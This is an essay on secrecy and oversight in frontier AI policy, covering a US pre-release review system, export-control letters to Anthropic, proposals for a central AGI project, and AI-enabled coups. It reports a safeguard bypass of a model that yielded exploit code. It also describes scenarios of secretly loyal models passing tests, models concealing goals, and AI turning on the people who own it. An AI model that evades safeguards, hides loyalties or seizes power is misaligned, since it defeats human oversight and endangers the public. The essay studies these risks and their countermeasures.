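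Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents trusted outsiders as the substitute for publishing safety information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company gives evaluators access much like an employee's and lets them publish their conclusions. Cotra thinks they should publish their evidence too, so that competing companies can copy safety practices that work, scientists with no stake in going faster can join the argument, and everyone can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property. Her case is strongest for evidence about how well safeguards work, which outsiders can use without learning how to speed up their own training.

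British legislators then questioned whether the commercial reason also justified withholding the redacted text from them. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), the company's head in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by December 11.

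Byrne is right that these are different requests, although sharing a secret more widely gives thieves more targets. METR (2026) described two near-misses of its own this year. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The risk of theft justifies making legislators read the document in a secure room, but not refusing to show it to them.

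### The cryptography request

The other case began in private last summer. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

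The New York Times first reported the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted the two companies to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Rumours were already circulating online that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the most widely used ciphers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

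The companies' joint statement of December 5 did not mention a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not reveal their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

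They also defended the research, arguing that people come to trust a cipher after it survives repeated attempts to break it. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. She had just argued in Fortune that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, though she favoured careful disclosure.

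Goldwasser's argument is convincing if adversaries are already close to finding the weaknesses, because a pause would keep only the defenders from learning about them. It is weaker if adversaries are years behind and theft is their quickest way to learn of the weaknesses. In that case a pause could protect everyone until organisations have replaced the vulnerable encryption. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because the evidence is secret.

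Withholding the methods passes Thompson's test fairly easily, because the companies announced it. The request to pause is harder to judge, because if officials had announced it in the summer, foreign intelligence services would have learned that the companies had found something worth hiding.

A general law would avoid this difficulty. Congress could require AI companies to report serious weaknesses in widely used encryption and let a named agency order a 90-day pause. A court would have to approve any extension, and the agency would have to publish each order once defenders had had time to act. Adversaries would learn from the law only that such orders were possible. The government's handling of the matter may have been "smart, proactive thinking", as VandeHei calls it, but voters cannot judge that if officials never have to disclose their request.

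The months of silence also harmed defenders. The replacement standards already existed, so the government could have urged organisations to adopt them faster without explaining why. The NSA did not warn the public until the beginning of December, which was still sooner than the companies expected.

### Could the government classify AI research?

A company can refuse a request, at least in principle. Some people want the government to be able to classify AI research, as it does nuclear research. Mark and Scher think this is sound policy, but they find that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, would make it difficult.

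The First Amendment protects research in universities and probably also in companies, though perhaps less strongly. An order not to publish research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional, and the government has to show that publication would pose a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Congress would probably also have to pass a new law, because agencies can't claim such a large power for themselves.

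The Atomic Energy Act is the obvious model for keeping AI information secret, but courts have rarely tested its broadest claim, that the government can restrict even information drawn from public sources. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works that was based on public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

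Most AI research would be harder to suppress than a bomb design. If a paper explained how to train models at half the usual cost, disaster would follow only after someone had gathered the computers, trained a dangerous model and then misused it or lost control of it, so the harm would be neither direct nor immediate. The harm from publishing a working attack on encryption that banks and hospitals still use would come much closer to being both. Part of it would also be irreparable, because nobody can protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. A government could argue that a small chance of extinction should count for as much as a near-certain smaller harm, but the test that Mark and Scher describe mostly excludes distant dangers.

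Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The law on software is unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence for his encryption program, and a district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case left no binding precedent. If Mark and Scher are right about weights, the government has the most freedom to require secrecy where it is most justified. Congress could then require strict protection for the weights of a dangerous model and leave researchers free to argue about how it works.

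Informal requests avoid most of these legal tests. The Supreme Court has held that officials can violate the First Amendment by coercing private parties without a formal order, but someone has to bring the case. A company has little reason to sue if it already wants to keep its methods from competitors and hopes to stay on good terms with the government.

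## The unpublished US system for reviewing frontier models

The US government also relies on requests to check frontier models before their release. President Trump set up the system by executive order in June 2026, and officials say they finished its rules in August. They had not published the rules by early November. Most of what outsiders know comes from the government's treatment of two companies that summer and from a lawsuit.

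### The order of June 2

The White House presented Executive Order 14409 as a cybersecurity measure. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order's aims as stronger cyber defence, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Mythos Preview had shown two months earlier how many serious flaws a model could find, so officials had good reason to want to see such models early.

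The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. In the same period, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose those partners together.

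Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before everyone else. Press reports often described this instead as a 30-day review before public release.

Under section 3(c), that part of the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or any other required permission to release a model. The president could hardly have required one, because he invoked no statute that would support a licensing system. Under another clause, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer can't use it to challenge unfair treatment.

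The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it significant that an intelligence agency would lead the evaluation of commercial AI. It also warned that companies might come to treat the voluntary steps as expected, which began to happen within a month.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

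On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

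Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a widely used model because of an ability attackers could easily have found elsewhere.

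Officials could reasonably defend the first few days of the order by saying that nobody could have established this on a Friday evening and that a short stop was the cautious choice. That defence doesn't justify an order that applied "until further notice" with no public explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

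On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

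OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it instead offered the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

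The delay was much shorter than the 30 days in the executive order. But the framework did not yet exist, so OpenAI could not have known when the 30 days had started or what would happen if they ran out. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the episode that Anthropic was the first example of a policy for the whole industry rather than a special case.

### The lawsuit over the framework

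The White House said it finalised the framework on August 1, the deadline in the order, but it kept the text secret. On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. The group sued four federal bodies on September 1 and sought a preliminary injunction (an early court order) to make them answer. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group accepts that frontier models need rigorous testing, but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the text was still unpublished.

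The government soon answered with 132 pages of records. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by the speed but said the records revealed the framework only "very partly". On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things: the framework itself, the terms for joining a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for all this. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, still listed which models the framework covers as unknown to outsiders.

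On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the index that came with it. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and said they could not separate out any part for release:

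| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24, which officials cite as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privilege only |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |

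Details in the index weaken the case for secrecy. Officials cited national security to withhold the framework and the partner messages, but not the record on legal authority, which they withheld under rules that protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice. Those rules serve a good purpose by helping officials get candid advice, but they aren't meant to keep attackers away from dangerous models.

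The first partner message shows that by June 25, officials were already telling companies which customers could have early access, more than five weeks before they finished the framework. The finished framework cannot have guided those first choices, though officials may have had sensible criteria in mind.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6. A judge could still order the government to release some of the pages.

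### How a voluntary review becomes binding

No law requires a developer to hand over a model because the NSA has classed it as covered, but developers are under pressure to do so because the Commerce Department can restrict their exports afterwards. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, and officials don't have to publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never sent one as broad as the one it sent to Anthropic.

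According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could help foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses doubt that either applies. The regulation concerns users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners.

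It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A person who types a question to Fable 5 sees an answer, but not the model's weights or code. The department could reply that foreign developers can collect enough answers to train an imitation. However, its rules don't treat the machine-readable form of a program as released source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay therefore calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

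A government order can make a company obey even when its legal basis is doubtful. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026, reposted from Bloomberg). A company that thinks such an order is unlawful must either risk prosecution or comply while it goes to court, and its competitors keep selling in the meantime. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

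A rough calculation shows why a developer might agree to wait. OpenAI's broad launch came about 12 days late, while Anthropic's models were under controls for 18 days. If only lost days mattered, a company should agree to the government's request only if it thinks the chance of a similar order is greater than 12/18, or about 67%. But the letter had no end date, so a company could not count on getting its model back after 18 days. If it expected a 60-day shutdown, the threshold would fall to 20%. The true threshold is probably lower still, because withdrawing a product that customers already depend on hurts a company more than launching it late.

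The Center for American Progress goes further and says the administration was punishing companies that did not comply with its requests. The evidence for that is weak. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 12 there was no finished framework for it to refuse. The order shows that officials could punish a refusal, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had refused anything. Developers may find this more worrying than punishment for a refusal, because cooperation had not protected the company.

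The review system is harder to describe as voluntary after at least one company, Anthropic, had to cooperate to get its models back. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, lend staff to help test them, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work, but according to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that he had done so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, among other conditions.

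### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires developers to get official permission before releasing a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order effectively created such a system, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. The Center for American Progress, which is on the opposite side politically, reaches the same conclusion.

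The government can point to its explicit disclaimer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats the review as voluntary. It warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, but nobody outside the system knows whether any have.

"Licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 episode well, since a company with a finished product waited for officials to approve its launch. Two companies' experience in one month is weaker evidence that the label fits the whole industry. The partner messages show that the selection of early users outlasted the June emergency, continuing until at least mid-September. If a large developer released a covered model without review and the government did nothing, that would be strong evidence against the label.

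A formal licence would in some ways be better for developers and the public. Congress could require the agency to decide by a deadline using a published standard, and a company that was refused a licence could appeal. Under the present arrangement, officials can say there is no licence, so no one has a refusal to challenge. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

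### Favouritism and the advantage of size

Critics worry most about what officials could do with so much discretion. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. A president could also approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

There is no evidence that either has happened. Anthropic's treatment raises suspicion because the Defense Department had designated it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, during a dispute over the military's use of its technology. But the government also restrained OpenAI, and it restored Anthropic's models fairly quickly. Outsiders can't tell whether officials treated the companies equally, because there is no published standard to compare their decisions with. Secrecy also hurts honest officials,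 who can't show that they acted fairly.

The system may also favour large firms. The order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. The Chokepoint State argues that the leading developers gain from such a partnership because it lets them help decide who enters their market. It reports that one law firm was already urging companies to approach agencies and position themselves as trusted partners. A bank with a Washington office can do that more easily than a rural hospital, although another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools.

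De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says that roughly 100 organisations are approved and that nobody has published the criteria for joining them. Who is approved affects safety as well as fairness, because everyone else must wait to repair their systems. The largest developers are also disadvantaged, because the government delays their releases.

Developers that object to a decision have no known route of appeal. De Mooy thinks they should get a written explanation, with narrow redactions for security, and be able to appeal to another authority. She also thinks they should be free to release the model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop them. That rule would suit a model that the developer can withdraw later, but not one whose weights are published.

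### What the government has reason to hide

The framework is seven pages long, and officials say they cannot release any of it. Some of it may well deserve to be kept secret. Because the text is unavailable, the judgements below are about what such a framework would normally contain.

| Part of the system | What secrecy would protect | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and scoring | The value of the test | Keep secret |
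| Ways around a model's safeguards | Users and companies, until the developer closes the gap | Keep secret until then |
| Names of trusted partners | Organisations that thieves might target | Some case for delay, though Anthropic named its own launch partners in April |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Nothing obvious | Publish |
| Abilities that bring a model under review | The value of the threshold | Publish the kinds of ability |
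| Deadlines, and what happens when they pass | Nothing obvious | Publish |
| Who decides, and under what law | Private legal advice | Publish the decision-maker and the law, but not necessarily the advice |
| Routes of appeal | Nothing obvious | Publish |

De Mooy shows that the government already knows how to publish thresholds while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Its export rules have done this for decades, with thresholds such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer. A company could work out whether it needed a licence without learning how officials tested its product.

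AI abilities are harder to measure than key lengths, so a published threshold would be less exact. Officials might also fear that adversaries would learn what to build from a list of worrying abilities, though the executive order already reveals that the government is looking for advanced hacking ability, and the companies advertise how good their models are at it. An adversary would learn very little from a published review deadline.

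De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed. If it was safe to publish those reports in May, the administration should be able to explain what changed in June.

### What one administration's choices can prove

The case supports the prediction that democracies under pressure will centralize decisions about AI and make them in secret. An unpublished framework was complete less than four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, under a president who had promised to remove burdens on AI companies.

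It is much weaker evidence that safety requires such a system. To show that, the government would have to explain why a more open arrangement would have failed, and nobody has tried one. Bargaining also affected the length of the review. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the final order cut the maximum from 90 days in a draft to 30, and that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow their releases. Thirty days may be enough to test a model, but officials who gave up two-thirds of the time after companies complained can hardly say that safety dictated every detail.

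Some of the secrecy followed from an earlier political choice. The Just Security analysis of the June 12 letter observes that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules may be left with only private, one-off directives. The administration had rescinded its predecessor's export rule for AI, and it did not wait for Congress to pass a new law. In van Buuren's terms, this is a strategic limit at most, because a government that asked for a statute would not need to rely on letters. Bills before Congress would make parts of the process more open.

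Critics also can't use this one unaccountable system to prove that an accountable one would be equally safe. An administration may handle secrecy badly when some secrecy is necessary, and a better one might have sent Anthropic a similar letter. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Results would help to settle this, but officials have not published any. If the reviews had stopped a dangerous release, or if trusted partners had used their head start to repair important systems, the government would have a strong argument for keeping the programme. It could publish how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how many reviews ended in restrictions, and still keep the test questions secret. Without even those figures, Congress can't tell whether the 30 days make anyone safer.

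## A single central project and the power of those who run it

Under the 2026 review system, private companies build frontier models and officials can inspect them. Some people want the government to bring the most advanced AI work in the United States into one state-led project instead. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Supporters expect such a project to be fast and secret as well as centralised, so it would combine most of what safety requires according to the incompatibility claim.

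### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a central project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of AGI project. The leading companies would merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

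Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect its model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. He also expects competing companies to race through the most dangerous period, while a single project with a lead could use part of it to delay a risky training run. He does not want a chief executive to have sole command of what he expects to be the most powerful military weapon in the world. He argues that democracies put their armies under elected governments, and that the courts, laws and habits that restrain those governments have lasted for centuries.

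He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, and says his main claim is a prediction rather than a recommendation. Fortune (2025) reports that he now runs a hedge fund focused on AI, so he has money at stake in how seriously people take his forecasts.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar project its top recommendation, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. Those details would determine who commanded the finished system.

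For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how such a project would work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so they share Aschenbrenner's view of security. But they worry more than he does about the project's own leaders. A political appointee with a four-year term, they write, might end up with more power than any leader in history. They therefore want an equivalent of the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked.

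The American nuclear chain of command is a strange model to choose, because it restrains everyone except the president. Copying it might stop a rogue engineer from misusing the AI system, but it would not stop the person at the top. An AI system can also do far more than a missile. A nuclear order specifies little more than whether to launch and at what, while the user of a superintelligent system could ask it for almost anything.

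Harris and Harris ask how to validate the instructions that people give the system, how many people should approve a major decision, and how to remove a leader whom a foreign power has compromised, but they leave these questions open. They suggest that separate leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI should all sign off on dangerous training runs. They would also forbid anyone to use a highly persuasive model alone.

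They accept that such checks take time and expose secrets to more people. But everyone they consulted agreed that a superintelligence data centre would use too much energy to hide from China. If China is bound to know about the project, the US government has little reason to conceal its existence, budget or chain of command from American voters.

No such project exists so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the essay's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of the technological ones were holding up but most of the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner predicted, and the president had not started a project using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to accept defence contracts. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028, so he may yet be right. But within weeks,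 officials were ordering Anthropic to restrict its models and choosing which customers got early access to new ones, while the companies still built and owned them. The government can evidently gain a good deal of control without a merger.

### Whether one project would be safer

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds the safety benefits of a merger surprisingly uncertain. American companies would stop racing one another, but teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could slow the race between companies without a merger. Some competition is also useful, because companies that want to appear responsible publish safety research and look for faults in their rivals' systems.

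The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled all its AI chips, it might move faster and build a long enough lead to have time to pause, but China might respond by pooling its own. A government that had justified the project as a race would find it politically difficult to stop when stopping mattered most. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't help to secure several companies instead.

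In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence rests on the assumption that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That assumption also makes the race extremely dangerous, they argue, because a rival that shares it has every reason to act before it loses. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* also argues that powerful states will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and calls an American "AI Manhattan Project" ill-advised. Harris and Harris expect the two countries to sabotage each other's work too, but they think this is just as likely if private companies stay in charge. If Harris and Harris are right, the danger comes from getting close to superintelligence and does not depend on who owns the laboratory.

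Forethought concludes that centralising AI development is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stresses its uncertainty. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a higher estimate might reasonably accept more political risk in return for fewer projects.

Suppose five projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, compared with 95% for a single project. But suppose that centralising also adds a chance *s* that whoever runs the project seizes power. The chance of avoiding both outcomes is then 0.95 × (1 − *s*), which falls to the five-project level when *s* is about 18.5%. If the added chance of a seizure is higher than that, the single project is the more dangerous choice.

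The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate, and the result depends on several assumptions. A disaster at any project harms everyone equally, a seizure of power is as bad as a disaster, and the two happen independently. Changing the assumptions about racing and shared methods moves the threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Chance of disaster with five projects | Chance of disaster with one | Added chance of a seizure that cancels the advantage |
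|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 5% each | 23% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Racing raises each of the five to 8% | 34% | 5% | 31% |
| Regulation cuts each of the five to 2% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The single project races China harder, at 10% | 23% | 10% | 14% |
| About half of each project's risk is a flaw they all share | 14% | 5% | 10% |
| All of the risk is a flaw they all share | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The most important complication is probably that projects can share the same flaw. If companies train their models in similar ways, a safety method that fails at one is likely to fail at the others. In the extreme case, where a method fails at all of them or at none, five projects are no more dangerous than one, and merging them does not improve safety.

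This matters for people who are very worried about losing control of AI. Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former researchers at leading companies how likely people were to lose control of superintelligence, and typical answers ranged from 10% to 80%. With five independent risks of 10%, the threshold for *s* would rise to 34%, which would seem to favor merging strongly. But the risks aren't independent if they are that high because nobody knows how to control such a system. All the projects would then have the same flaw, and it would be better to build none of them until somebody does know.

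The threshold also depends on how bad a seizure of power would be. Someone who thought it half as bad as the disaster would accept an added chance of up to 37%. Dahl thought experts had no special right to make this kind of choice between risks for everyone else.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

The ways a seizure of power might happen are fairly clear, though nobody can measure how likely one is. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Aschenbrenner lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks that he says make a government project safer than a private one. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove that check by replacing the people who might refuse.

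A government or company could openly build systems that obey one person. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military crisis in which officials hurriedly buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey, which could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

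An AI system's loyalty could also be hidden. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, and the army might eventually buy a system that had passed every test but was still loyal to the executive. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. Such deception was still basic and easy to detect when Davidson and colleagues wrote.

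The third route, which doesn't require robots in the army, is that a few people could have much better AI than everyone else and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign. Many employees can now use their company's strongest models because they need them for research, but they will no longer have that reason once AI does the research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. If that happened, delaying a model's release by a few months would leave the public, the legislature and every competitor years behind.

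These routes reinforce one another, and a single project would make them all easier. Outsiders would lack the skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties, because no rival would have comparable technology. The army and the civil service would depend on one supplier. And no competitor would push the project to sell its best models.

All this requires AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and two of the routes also require governments to put it in charge of important institutions. Nobody has staged such a coup, so the evidence consists of arguments and invented scenarios. Still, the argument's starting point is well founded. Coups are rare in mature democracies largely because soldiers won't take part, and that protection would be lost if AI replaced them.

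If AI could replace soldiers and officials, Scarry's objection to nuclear weapons, that they let a government fight without its people's cooperation, would also apply to policing, tax collection and running elections. The technology makes this replacement possible, but a government can choose to keep people in these posts. In van Buuren's terms, most of the public's loss of this check on government is therefore a strategic limit, though one that would be hard to avoid if a rival army automated first.

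### Countermeasures and their weak points

Davidson and colleagues recommend first that developers train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone build a hidden loyalty into an AI. They also recommend that armies buy from several independent developers and that no single person command enough AI systems to stage a coup.

Enforcing the rules takes technical work. Auditors would search models for hidden goals, and they need a lot of access to do it well. In one experiment, teams that could inspect a model's training data found the goal researchers had planted in the model, while a team that could only question it did not. A company could also have two people review all the code used in training, assign different stages of training to different teams, and store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places so that anyone with access could detect tampering.

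They would also share access as widely as is safe. Several government bodies would oversee the AI's military abilities, while nearly everyone, including every political party, could use it for help with strategy and planning. Otherwise a president might have excellent AI advice that the opposition could not get.

A powerful leader could remove these safeguards before seizing power. Davidson and colleagues concede this but think safeguards would still help. A president can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and other powerful people would resist losing their own access. Many leaders might also never think of seizing power unless an easy opportunity came along. This is a good reply for opportunists, but it is weaker for a determined president whose party controls the legislature, or a chief executive who controls the auditors.

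It is also unclear what a law-abiding AI should do when the law is in dispute. If a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal, a robot army sides with the president by obeying it and with the court by refusing. Someone has to write the rule for such cases beforehand. At the moment that would probably be the developer, though a legislature would have a much better claim.

Some people think AI seizing power for itself is a greater danger than people using AI to seize power. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that the two are connected, because a person who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with a great deal of power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a coup might succeed only until the AI systems turned on their owner. If so, a coup by people would also carry some risk of an AI takeover,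 which is a reason to consider it nearly as bad.

### Companies as guardians

The danger also exists if the companies stay separate. Aschenbrenner finds it quite plausible that, if private laboratories build the technology, one chief executive could overthrow the US government. Davidson and colleagues also see a serious risk with several companies, though a smaller one than with a single project. Therefore, only the extra risk from centralising counts against a merger.

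Anthropic shows how few people can control such a company. According to its filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the trust's members may not directly hold company stock. On almost every other matter, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be changed by amendment.

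This arrangement has some advantages. Founders whom investors can't outvote are free to delay a profitable but dangerous model, and trustees with no stock have less reason to rush it. Power is also split between the two groups. But ordinary shareholders have almost no say, and voters can influence either group only through the law, so Dahl's questions about who chooses the guardians and who dismisses a bad one apply here too.

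Formal governance may also fail in practice. Aschenbrenner notes that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

This matters more if Anthropic and OpenAI keep future frontier models for internal use only, which some of their staff have discussed, according to Mills's November report in Axios. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

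Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it. But it also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, even if everyone involved has good motives. The company could use the model to build a better one, widening the gap between its abilities and everyone else's. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models could have the same effect if the company keeps developing them.

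A company in this position would not yet be a guardian in Dahl's sense, because Congress could still pass a law forcing it to open up or shut down. It would come close to being one if its private systems became so good at persuasion, hacking or legal strategy that the company could evade or overturn any such law. A company should therefore keep a model internal only if the model gets more outside scrutiny than a released one would. Independent auditors and officials from more than one branch of government should be able to examine the model, and enough employees should keep access to it that they would notice if the company's leaders misused it.

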